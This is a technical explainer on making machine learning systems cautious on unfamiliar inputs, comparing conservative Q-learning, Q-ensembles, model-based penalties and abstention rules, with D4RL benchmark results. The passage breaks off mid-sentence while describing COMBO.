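# Built-in pessimism and explicit uncertainty estimates as ways to make AI systems cautious

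## Two ways to make a system cautious on unfamiliar inputs

A machine learning system's predictions are most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. On an unfamiliar input, a prediction can be badly wrong but look like any other. Engineers can make a system cautious on such inputs in two broad ways. The first, built-in pessimism, is to train the system to predict low values or fall back to a safe answer where training data is lacking. The second is to have the system produce an explicit uncertainty estimate, a separate number for how unsure it is, which is then used in a penalty or a decision rule. Both approaches are used in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past behavior, and in classifiers and language models that can decline to answer.

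### Distribution shift and kinds of uncertainty

The usual guarantees of machine learning apply to new inputs from the same source as the training examples. A model that errs on 1 percent of held-out examples should err on about 1 percent of further examples of the same kind. Distribution shift is any change that makes new inputs differ in kind from the training examples. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that can decline to answer, gives the example of a self-driving car in dense fog, where a sound uncertainty estimate would make the car slow down or stop.

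A system that takes a series of actions can lead itself into unfamiliar situations. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) that learns to copy a perfect expert and errs at some small rate ε in the situations the expert met. Over a task of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can put the policy in a situation the expert never met, where the rate ε no longer applies and the mistakes may continue to the end. If the expert can also label the situations the policy itself reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps, H²ε is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and Hε is one mistake in the whole task.

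Some uncertainty has nothing to do with unfamiliarity. A person who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times knows the odds almost exactly but still cannot predict the next toss, because the toss itself is random. This randomness is irreducible noise. After only two tosses of a bent coin, the same person is also unsure of the odds. Uncertainty about the odds is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more is collected. Caution on unfamiliar inputs is mostly about epistemic uncertainty.

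Engineers most often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several models on the same task, average the predictions, and use the spread among them as the uncertainty estimate. If five models predict the payoff of an action as 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 0.7. For an action that the data hardly cover, they might predict 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 6.7. The textbook method trains each model on a different random resample of the data, though Levine and colleagues note that different random starting weights work about as well for neural networks. Either way, disagreement is only a proxy for error, because similar networks trained on the same data can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and so agree on a prediction that is far off.

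A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a single constant fitted on held-out data. This brings confidence closer to accuracy without changing the ranking of the possible answers. But a constant that suits one kind of data may not suit another. Rabanser warns that after the data shifts, a system that acts on its confidence may abstain too often or answer when it should have abstained.

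### How offline reinforcement learning comes to overestimate

In reinforcement learning, a system observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. An online learner improves by trial and error, while an offline learner has only a fixed record of such steps, such as hospital treatment histories or logs of human driving.

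Most of the methods in question rest on the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. If the Q-values of the best policy were known, acting well would be easy: in each state, take the action with the highest one. The record does not contain Q-values, however. It contains single steps. The Bellman update bridges the gap by adding the reward actually observed to the system's own current estimate of what comes next:

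target = r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Training moves Q(s, a) toward this target, going over the whole record many times. One estimate therefore serves as the training target for another, which is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a recorded step earned a reward of 1 and led to a state with three available actions, whose current estimates are 4, 5 and 9. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. But nobody in the record ever took the action estimated at 9 in that state, and its true value is 3. The other two estimates are accurate, so the correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The update therefore pushes an error of 3.6 into the estimate for a step that the record does cover, and the next round of updates will pass that error back to earlier steps.

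Errors in the estimates don't cancel out, because choosing the highest estimate favors those that are too high. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows this effect in a bandit, the simplest decision problem, with a single state and one choice among several actions, or "arms". If ten arms are all worth exactly zero and each is tried once, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in the rewards, every arm's estimate is right on average. But the highest of the ten estimates, which a maximizing system picks, averages about 1.5. With a hundred trials per arm, this falls to about 0.15. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, because the choice of arm and the errors in the estimates come from the same data, so the choice tends to land on a large positive error. When some arms have been tried less than others, the arm with the fewest trials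 has the noisiest average and is the most likely to have the highest estimate by chance.

An online learner would soon try the overrated action, get a lower reward than expected and reduce its estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action, so the error remains. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, on a simulated running robot. Trained on logged data alone, the robot ran better at first and then sharply worse with further training. More data did not generally prevent the decline, which distinguishes the effect from ordinary overfitting. In theory, the errors can grow much worse. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, describes a worst case over H steps for Q-values that are linear in d features, where errors of order √d at the last step grow to order d^(H/2) at the first. With four features and ten steps, and ignoring constants, the error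 grows from 2 to about 1,000.

### Where the line between the two routes runs

Built-in pessimism differs from an explicit uncertainty estimate in that it makes a system cautious without separately measuring how unsure the system is. Conservative Q-learning, for example, uses built-in pessimism. It adds a term to the training objective that pushes down whichever Q-values are high and, in its usual form, pushes up those of recorded actions. Unfamiliar actions end up with low values, but the method never measures how uncertain those values are. An ensemble of Q-networks whose disagreement lowers the training target uses an explicit estimate, because the penalty depends on the measured disagreement. This holds even though the penalty acts only during training and the finished policy doesn't output an uncertainty estimate.

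Many algorithms train two Q-networks and use the lower of their two estimates as the target, which is a borderline case between built-in pessimism and explicit uncertainty estimates. Che points out that the minimum of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. If the networks give 8 and 12, the minimum is 8, which is 10 minus 2. The gap is a crude measure of the networks' disagreement, so this method also uses an explicit uncertainty estimate, made with an ensemble of two.

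The same distinction applies to systems that answer questions. A classifier can learn to output "none of these" by default for anything outside its classes, or it can output a confidence that a later rule compares with a threshold.

### The pessimism principle

The theory of offline learning supports using explicit uncertainty estimates under certain conditions. Its central idea is the lower confidence bound, which is an action's estimated average reward minus a multiple of the estimate's uncertainty. The system chooses the action with the highest lower bound rather than the highest estimate. Suppose one action has averaged a reward of 0.6 over a hundred trials and another has earned 1.0 on its only trial. If the penalty is one divided by the square root of the number of trials, the first action scores 0.5 and the second scores 0, so the system chooses the first.

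Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that the penalty is needed. For any dataset size of 500 or more, they construct a two-armed bandit, with rewards between 0 and 1, in which picking the arm with the best average has an expected loss of almost 0.3. More data does not help, because one arm can still be left nearly untried. Picking the arm with the highest lower confidence bound instead keeps the expected loss under a limit that shrinks roughly as √(C/N), where N is the size of the dataset and 1/C is the share of it that comes from the best arm, so four times as much data halves that limit.

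Assume that the penalty on every arm is at least as large as the error in that arm's average. Then the true value of the chosen arm is at least its lower bound, which is at least the best arm's lower bound, or the system would have chosen the best arm. The best arm's lower bound is below its true value by at most twice its penalty, because the average may be too low by up to the penalty, and the penalty is then subtracted from it. So the loss is at most twice the penalty on the best arm, however large the penalties on the other arms are.

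Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks of many steps with pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm that works backward from the last step. At each step it estimates the Bellman target from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), clips the result to the range that rewards allow, and picks the best action in each state. It then uses the resulting values to estimate the target for the step before. With high probability, Γ must be at least as large as the error in the estimated target for every state, action and step simultaneously. If this condition holds, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path that the best policy would take. This is the bandit result added up over the steps. The data therefore need to cover the best policy's path well, but can be sparse elsewhere.

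If the record misses that course, the bound guarantees very little. Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that coverage is usually a tighter limit than model complexity, because even a linear model with five features needs an enormous dataset when the recorded behavior barely overlaps with the best behavior. Steier also notes a drawback of pessimism, which is that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

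How much this caution hurts performance depends on the penalty. A penalty based only on the number of trials is the same for an action with perfectly steady results as for an equally tested one with wildly varying results. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes this kind as "overly pessimistic" compared with a penalty that also adapts to the observed variance. No single setting is best for every dataset. Rashidinejad and colleagues compare bandit datasets in which the best arm supplies at least two thirds of the records with datasets in which it may supply as little as one sixth. On the first kind, it helps to make the penalty so heavy that the system in effect copies the most frequent choice. The same weight ruins the result on the second kind, and someone with a real dataset does not know which kind it is.

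Deep neural networks do not supply a penalty that meets the condition. With a small table of states and actions, one can count visits and let the penalty fall with the square root of the count. With Q-values that are linear in known, fixed features φ, Jin and colleagues prove that a formula works:

Γ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

Here the matrix Λ summarizes which combinations of features the record contains, and β is a scaling constant. The penalty is large when φ points in a direction that is rare in the record. A deep network learns its features as it trains, and the same state may never appear twice in its data, so neither the counts nor the linear proof applies. Steier warns that applying the linear bounds to arbitrary network features can produce misleading confidence. An ensemble's disagreement can still be measured, but it is not guaranteed to exceed the ensemble's error everywhere.

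Levine and colleagues explain why this shortfall does more harm in offline learning than in online learning. Online learners use uncertainty to explore, so the options they mark as promising can include many bad ones as long as the good ones are among them. An offline learner needs the estimate to track how reliable each Q-value is. The system learns little if the uncertainty estimate is too large, and the policy exploits unfamiliar actions if it is too small. Built-in pessimism also has a theoretical gap. Che notes that the update in conservative Q-learning is not confined to the small region of probable values that the theoretical analysis requires, so its estimates may drift far from the truth. For deep networks, then, the choice between the two approaches depends largely on how they perform in experiments.

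### When to abstain

For systems that answer questions, caution usually takes the form of abstention: declining to answer, or handing the decision to someone else. The rule for when to abstain follows from the payoffs. Let a right answer gain b, a wrong one lose c, and an abstention count as 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

p · b − (1 − p) · c

on average. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than c/(b + c). With payoffs of +1 and −4, the system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 4/5, or 0.8. With +2 and −3 the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6.

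Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, and usually write it with a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount in between for abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with an abstention penalty of 0.2, where the classifier should commit to a class only if its probability exceeds 0.8. This is equivalent to the +1 and −4 game, because subtracting 1 from each of the game's payoffs (+1, −4 and 0) and dividing by 5 gives 0, −1 and −0.2, which are the same penalties written as negative payoffs.

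The p in the rule is the true chance of being right, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that this is hard to estimate, above all with deep networks. A model that reports 85 percent confidence on answers of which only 70 percent are right will clear the 0.8 threshold and lose half a point per answer on average, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. But the rule depends only on which side of the threshold p lies, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* gives this as the reason a method can do without the probabilities. A system can learn directly when to answer, with the payoffs built into its training, so abstention can be built in too. Changing the payoffs afterward is then harder, because there is no separate threshold to move.

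Chow's rule and the pessimism principle also treat noise differently. Under Chow's rule, a system should abstain on a question with a truly random answer, however much data it has seen, because p is low. The pessimism principle penalizes a Q-value, which is already an average over random outcomes, so the penalty needs to cover only the uncertainty about that average that remains after seeing the data.

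### Reliability, over-caution and exploitability

Three measures serve to compare the two routes from case to case.

*Reliability* is how consistently a system is cautious when it should be. If a self-driving car is meant to slow down whenever fog blocks its cameras' view, but does so on only 95 of 100 foggy stretches and keeps its speed on the other five, those five are failures of reliability.

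*Over-caution* means avoiding actions or answers that would have been good. A program that reads scans and sends half of them to a radiologist, including hundreds it would have read correctly, may make no errors and still save little work. For systems that abstain, two standard measures describe the balance between errors and over-caution. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

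*Exploitability* is how easily an optimizer or an attacker finds inputs where the caution fails. Suppose a bank's model approves loans by itself when its confidence is high and passes the rest to a clerk. An applicant could exploit it by resubmitting the form with small changes until the confidence clears the threshold. Rabanser shows that whoever trains a model can also abuse its caution by making it report false uncertainty for a chosen group of people, who then get no service, while its overall accuracy stays high.

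A system can do well on reliability and badly on exploitability, because reliability is an average and exploitability depends on the worst input that can be found. If an uncertainty estimate fails on one input in a million, a random user will almost never notice. But a search that scores ten million candidates and keeps the highest will encounter about ten such failures on average, and if their scores are wrongly high, it will probably keep one of them.

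## Robot control from logged data

Researchers usually compare offline reinforcement learning methods on D4RL, a public collection of logged data from simulated robots. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), published in 2020, is the standard example of built-in pessimism in these comparisons. SAC-N and EDAC, both from 2021, use ensembles of Q-networks to estimate uncertainty explicitly.

D4RL's best-known tasks are to make one of three simulated bodies (halfcheetah, hopper or walker2d) run or hop forward. Each body has several datasets, most of them a million steps long. "Random" data come from random actions, "expert" data from a fully trained policy, and "medium" data from a policy about a third as good as the expert. "Medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data. "Medium-replay" contains everything a policy did while learning, up to the medium level, and "full-replay" continues to the expert level.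 The simulator is used only to score the finished policy, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

### How CQL lowers unfamiliar values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the ordinary Bellman update and add one term to the training objective. The Q-network learns to minimize

α · (average Q under μ − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ · (Q(s, a) − target)²

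Here μ is a distribution over actions that favors those with high current Q-values, and α sets the strength of the added term. In the most common version, μ is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so the penalty on an action grows as its Q-value rises. This makes CQL hard to exploit, because the penalty falls on the actions a maximizing policy would choose.

With a small table of states and actions, the objective has an exact solution. Write π_β for the share of the time that the recorded behavior chose an action in a given state. Each update then gives

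new Q(s, a) = target − α · (μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

Suppose α is 1 and μ gives an action a probability of 0.5. If the data policy chose that action 5 percent of the time, the penalty is 0.5/0.05 − 1 = 9. At 50 percent, the penalty is 0. At 80 percent, it is about −0.4, so the update raises the value slightly. These penalties are for one update. Later updates pass them back to earlier states, so a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to 100 when the discount factor is 0.99.

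CQL guarantees only that the policy's average value in each state is too low, not that every Q-value is, since some values go up. If the data policy chose a state's two actions 5 and 95 percent of the time and a new policy picks each half the time, the first action's value falls by 9 and the second's rises by about 0.5, so the policy's average falls by about 4.3. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when μ matches the policy, this reduction is never negative and is zero only if the policy copies the recorded behavior exactly. With limited data, the guarantee also requires α to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error.

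At a fixed α, the penalty depends on the ratio of μ to π_β, not on the number of samples. An action that appears 5 times in 100 visits to a state gets a penalty of 9, and so does one that appears 50,000 times in a million visits. A penalty equal to one over the square root of the count would be about 0.45 for the first action and 0.0045 for the second. The theory allows a smaller α as the dataset grows, but α is still one number for the whole dataset. In their D4RL runs, Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically to keep the gap between the Q-values of high-valued and recorded actions near a set limit. This adjustment is based on the Q-values, regardless of how much data they were estimated from.

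An appendix to the paper relates CQL to uncertainty estimation. Earlier methods tried to put a lower confidence bound under every Q-value. CQL without the upward push on recorded actions also produces such a bound, but needs no uncertainty estimate. Adding the upward push loses the bound on individual actions but tightens the one on the policy's value, which is what matters for choosing a policy. According to the appendix, uncertainty penalties alone had not been enough, and researchers often had to add a constraint keeping the policy near the recorded actions. The appendix also sketches a version of CQL that uses counts, with a penalty of α · (μ − π_β)/n for an action recorded n times. In the example above, this gives 0.09 for the action with 5 records and almost nothing for the one with 50,000. The deep-network version that the paper tests has no such count.

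In 2020, Kumar and colleagues ran experiments that favored CQL over ensembles. On three hopper datasets, they compared each method's predicted value for its own policy with the policy's true value. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43, compared with 23 to 157 without the upward push, so that part of the objective does reduce over-caution. Taking the minimum of several Q-networks gave predictions that were far too high. On the medium-expert data, the error was 3.7 million with two networks and 24,000 with twenty.

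### The minimum of many Q-values

Twenty networks turned out to be too few for the hopper. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, took soft actor-critic (SAC), which normally trains two Q-networks, and raised the number to N. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, SAC-N trains every network toward

target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′))

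and trains the policy to maximize the same minimum.

The minimum acts as a lower confidence bound. If the N estimates scatter like draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the smallest of ten lies on average about 1.5σ below m, and the smallest of five hundred about 3σ below. The ten-armed bandit described earlier shows the same effect in the opposite direction. Raising N increases the caution, but doubling the multiplier from 1.5 to 3 takes fifty times as many networks.

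The penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar actions because training pulls all the networks toward the same target on recorded actions but lets them differ on others. An and colleagues checked this on the halfcheetah-medium data with ten networks. Throughout training, the gap between the mean and the minimum of the networks' estimates was much larger for random actions than for actions from the policy that collected the data.

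Taking the minimum of several networks' predictions can fail close to the data. Suppose three networks all predict 10 for a recorded action. If their slopes in some direction are 2, 2 and 2.1, they predict 12, 12 and 12.1 for an action one unit away. The minimum has risen to 12 with almost no disagreement, although no record supports the increase. If the slopes are −2, 0 and 2, the predictions are 8, 10 and 12, and the minimum falls to 8. A robot's action has several dimensions, and a policy trained to maximize the minimum needs only one direction in which the slopes agree. An and colleagues prove that such a direction exists when the networks' gradients (their slopes in every action dimension) nearly coincide. They also found that SAC-N did worse on hopper-medium when the gradients were more closely aligned.

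EDAC, short for Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic, adds a penalty for aligned gradients. At each recorded action, it computes the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. Training reduces the average similarity, with a weight η. The networks still agree on the recorded action, but their predictions diverge for actions around it. Where other recorded actions lie nearby, the Bellman update brings the predictions back together, so the networks disagree mostly where data are missing. With 50 networks on hopper-medium, the score was 7.3 at η = 0 and 101.6 at η = 1.

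Forcing the predicted values themselves apart did not work when An and colleagues tried it on walker2d-expert. The Q-values either exploded or fell far too low, and the best policy earned a reward of 511, against 5,236 for EDAC. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation among networks was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones. EDAC separated the two kinds of action much more clearly, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 10.5.

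### Scores on D4RL

An and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. Their scores for some of the datasets, and the average over the 18 running and hopping datasets, were:

| Dataset | Copying the recorded actions | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 43.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| hopper-medium | 54.1 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| walker2d-medium | 70.9 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
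| halfcheetah-expert | 91.8 | 97.3 | 105.2 | 106.8 |
| hopper-expert | 107.7 | 106.5 | 110.3 | 110.1 |
| walker2d-expert | 108.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 115.1 |
| Average of 18 datasets | 49.9 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| pen-human (robotic hand) | 25.8 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 52.1 |
| pen-cloned (robotic hand) | 38.3 | 27.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

The ensembles gain most on the medium data, where a policy has to act differently from the logged data to do well. They gain less on expert data, where copying the logged actions works nearly as well as any other method. Ordinary SAC with two networks averaged 16.2, but it scored 86.8 on halfcheetah-full-replay, a broad dataset, slightly beating every cautious method.

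An and colleagues also measured how far each policy's actions were from the recorded ones on the medium datasets. CQL stayed closer to the recorded actions than SAC-N and EDAC, which chose from a wider range. The tabular solution predicts this, because CQL penalizes actions that depart from the recorded ones even when an ensemble would agree on their value. Staying close is over-cautious only if better actions were available, as they evidently were on hopper-medium, where the ensembles scored about 40 points more.

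To get its results, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks on the hopper tasks, compared with 10 on halfcheetah, and it used 5.1 GB of graphics memory with 500 networks. EDAC needed at most 50 networks and 1.8 GB. It trained faster than CQL but used more memory than CQL's 1.4 GB.

SAC-N also failed on pen-human, where a simulated hand has to turn a pen after learning from 25 human demonstrations, about 5,000 steps in all. It scored 9.5, below CQL's 35.2 and below simply copying the demonstrations. Epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when data are this scarce, so the failure counts against the reliability of the plain ensemble. An and colleagues suggest the small dataset as a partial cause. EDAC avoided this failure, but with η set to 1,000, compared with at most 5 on the running and hopping tasks, so the researchers in effect had to set by hand how much the ensemble would disagree. CQL's score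 is also uncertain, because its original paper reported 55.8 on this task and An and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

The comparison also favors the ensembles because An and colleagues tuned the number of networks, and for EDAC also η, partly dataset by dataset, while CQL ran mostly on one default setting. Too much diversity can ruin a policy. On hopper-medium-replay, raising η, which increases diversity, from 2 to 5 cut EDAC's score from 100.2 to 20.6. Someone with only a log from a real robot could not try several settings on the robot and keep the best. But more networks did not help CQL on hopper-medium, where using 100 instead of two lowered its score from 61.9 to 43.7.

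Results from a later method, ReBRAC (2023), suggest that tuning and design explain part of the gap. ReBRAC extends TD3+BC, a simple method that penalizes a policy for moving away from the recorded actions. It therefore has built-in caution and no large ensemble, but its designers chose the network architecture and penalty strengths carefully. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) collects published scores on nine D4RL datasets, in which TD3+BC averages 76.4, CQL 78.3, ReBRAC 89.7 and EDAC 92.9. EDAC, the best ensemble, is thus 14.6 points ahead of CQL but only 3.2 ahead of ReBRAC. This does not show how CQL would do with the same care, since ReBRAC differs from it in more than tuning.

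SAC-N looks less reliable in the same collection, where it averages 83.5, compared with 92.7 on those nine datasets in An and colleagues' own results. Most of the difference comes from hopper-medium, where SAC-N scores 40.8 in the collection and 100.3 in An and colleagues' results. The averages for CQL and EDAC differ by less than a point between the two sources. Taking the plain minimum over an ensemble can evidently do very well or fail on the same data, depending on details of the run.

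### Problems with a shared minimum

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) identifies a flaw in how SAC-N, EDAC and many similar methods train their ensembles. Every network learns from the same target, which already includes the pessimism. Under some conditions, this can raise an estimate above the ensemble's ordinary average.

When networks share targets, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can raise a value estimate, because changing a network's prediction at one input also changes its predictions elsewhere, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose an estimate depends on the values at two other points with weights of 1 and −0.5, and the networks' predictions at those points have standard deviations of 1 and 3. With shared targets, the penalties are weighted the same way as the values, so the total penalty is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Subtracting it raises the estimate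 by 0.5.

The fix is to give each network its own target, built from its own estimate of the next state, and to measure the networks' disagreement only at the end. Each network then carries its own errors through the weights. If the errors at the two points are independent, the standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5² × 3²), or about 1.8. A standard deviation can't be negative, so the penalty never becomes a bonus. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove this difference between shared and separate targets for infinitely wide networks and a penalty of one standard deviation. They also ran 1,000 small random simulations with linear models, excluded those in which the updates could diverge, and found that shared targets produced a bonus somewhere in 221 of the rest.

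The MSG algorithm trains independent networks and has the policy maximize the mean of their estimates minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is set separately, so making the policy more cautious does not require more networks. The clearest test was AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze and is rewarded only near the goal. In the data, the robot runs along arbitrary paths, so the policy has to combine parts of different runs. In 2020, CQL was the only method in Kumar and colleagues' comparison to score above zero on the large mazes, with 15.8 and 14.9. MSG with 64 networks reached 72.6 and 71.4. Versions that trained the networks on shared targets differed from MSG by two lines of code, and they failed on the AntMaze tasks with both 4 and 64 networks.

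On the running and hopping tasks, a shared minimum did as well as MSG when both used four networks. With 64, the shared minimum did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's results held steady. This conflicts with An and colleagues' finding that more networks helped a shared minimum. Differences in implementation may be the cause.

Independent targets do not help when all the networks make the same mistake. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG sometimes also needed a CQL-style term, either because the dataset was narrow or because the robot's motion was very sensitive. A narrow dataset, such as one with only expert actions, gives the networks no examples of bad actions to learn from. With sensitive bodies like the hopper or walker2d, a small deviation can have serious consequences. Ensembles whose networks share most of their parameters need less computation, but they were unreliable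 on the mazes. Training with 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one.

Another objection, from Chenreddy and Delage's *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that SAC-N takes the lowest value of each action separately and so ignores how the values vary together. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 4, and another values them at 4 and 10. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 7 according to either network. The separate minimums are both 4, so SAC-N values the policy at 4. Chenreddy and Delage replace the minimum with a set of plausible combinations of values and use the worst combination in the set, which can avoid this extra pessimism. They also object that ensembles often confuse a lack of data with irreducible noise, and so may penalize an action for having variable results.

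### Penalties scaled by estimated uncertainty

Two methods from 2026 put an uncertainty estimate inside a method with built-in caution. CQ2L, from Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, changes CQL's fixed α into one that depends on the state and action. Before training the policy, it trains a separate network to output a familiarity score M between 0 and 1, which is near 1 for state-action pairs that resemble the data. In the simplest form of the rule, the strength of the penalty is

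α(s, a) = (1 − M(s, a)) · α₀

When α₀ is 10, the penalty strength is 1 for an action with a familiarity of 0.9 and 9 for an action with a familiarity of 0.1. Most familiarity scores were high, which made the penalty too weak, so the final version uses a curve fitted to the spread of scores in each dataset.

CQ2L averaged 91.4 on nine running and hopping datasets, against 79.1 for CQL. Unlike CQL, CQ2L also made up to 90,000 queries during training about which of two actions was better. The answers came from the Q-function of a stronger policy, which was trained with a method that continues with live trials after the offline phase. The 12-point gain therefore combines the effects of the scaled penalty and this extra information.

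Upadhyay's UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids overestimation by never using the values of unrecorded actions in its training targets. IQL estimates how good a state is from the recorded actions alone, and a fixed setting τ controls how much weight the better actions get. At τ = 0.5 the estimate is an ordinary average, and at 0.9 it is close to the value of the best recorded actions. UNIQ lowers τ in states where the members of a small ensemble disagree and raises it where they agree. It judges how large a disagreement is by dividing it by the size of the prediction errors on held-out data. It also subtracts κ times the disagreement from the values used as training targets.

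UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the nine datasets, compared with a published average of 81.6 for IQL. It scored higher on all nine, by 8.1 points on hopper-medium but by only 0.1 to 1.5 points on the halfcheetah datasets. Upadhyay attributes the small gains to halfcheetah's smooth motion and even data coverage, which leave less for an adaptive penalty to improve. Some of the evidence is shaky, because on hopper-medium-replay UNIQ scored 101.6 in the main results but 59.3 in the single run used to test its components.

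Those component tests also show that an uncertainty penalty can easily make a policy too cautious. On hopper-medium-replay, the score was 58.1 with κ at 0 and 13.7 with κ at 1. Upadhyay therefore chose κ separately for each task. This gave an average score of 59.4 over four datasets, compared with 57.7 when κ was 0 throughout, so subtracting the disagreement from the targets added less than two points even after tuning.

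## Planning in a learned simulator

CQL, SAC-N and EDAC learn Q-values directly from the log. Model-based methods first use the log to train a simulator, usually a group of neural networks that predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. The policy then trains in this simulator, where it can try actions that aren't in the log. This lets the policy go well beyond the logged behavior, but it will also find any place where the simulator wrongly predicts a high reward.

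Most of these methods build on a procedure called MBPO. It starts the simulator in a recorded state, runs the current policy for k steps (often between one and five), and stores the simulated steps alongside the recorded ones. Soft actor-critic then trains the Q-networks and the policy on the mixture. The runs are short because errors build up as each prediction becomes the input to the next.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *MOPO* that planning in a learned simulator, even without a safeguard, works better on logged data than soft actor-critic alone. On hopper-medium-replay it scored 49.8, while soft actor-critic scored 1.9. One reason they consider is that a simulator learns more from the same log, because every recorded step contains a complete next state to predict. But the results were erratic. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the simulator method without a safeguard scored 9.7,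 while copying the recorded actions scored 35.8.

### Penalties and halt states

MOPO, short for Model-based Offline Policy Optimization, subtracts a penalty from every simulated reward:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the simulator is about the next state, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula comes from a result showing that the simulator's error about a policy's total reward is the sum, along the simulated path, of its one-step errors about the next state's value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that no state is worth more than 100. If the simulator predicts the wrong next state 1 percent of the time, its error about the next state's value is at most 1 on average, so a penalty of 1 covers it.

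If u is at least as large as the simulator's error everywhere, and λ has the right scale, the penalized simulator never overestimates a policy. The learned policy then falls short of any other policy by at most twice the penalties that the other policy would collect in the simulator. This is the factor of two from the pessimism principle, and it depends on the same condition. In practice, each network in MOPO's simulator outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and u is the largest of the standard deviations, which is not guaranteed to meet that condition. Yu, Thomas and colleagues mostly tried λ at 1 and 5 and kept whichever gave the better final score.

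*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard stop instead. Its simulator has four networks, and the uncertainty estimate is the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the simulator moves the robot into a halt state, where it stays and receives a low reward at every further step. The guarantee depends on how soon the best policy would reach unknown states. If that happens after T steps, the loss relative to the best policy is at most 200 · 0.99^T, with rewards between −1 and 1, γ at 0.99 and the simulator's other errors ignored. This bound is about 73 for T = 100 and 1.3 for T = 500.

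Suppose a large reward lies beyond three unfamiliar states. MOPO subtracts a penalty for each state and may still choose the route, but MOReL rules it out if the networks' disagreement is above the threshold. In principle, this makes MOReL more over-cautious than MOPO. Both ideas remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty for epistemic uncertainty when training policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that cuts simulated runs short in unreliable regions, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a halt state whose value is zero.

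The safeguards help, but not on every task. Without the halt state, Kidambi and colleagues' policies for the hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred rounds of training. With it, they improved almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic simulator never rose much above the true return. MOPO's penalty made no difference on halfcheetah-medium-replay, where the return was about 6,400 either way. On halfcheetah-jump, a task that takes the robot far from its data, the penalty raised the average return from −980.8 to 4016.6.

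### COMBO's penalty on simulated experience

COMBO keeps MOPO's simulator but drops the uncertainty estimate. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, include people who had worked on MOPO, MOReL and CQL, and their method carries CQL's objective over to simulated experience. Training pushes down the Q-values of state-action pairs from simulated runs and pushes up those of recorded pairs. With a small table of states and actions, each update gives

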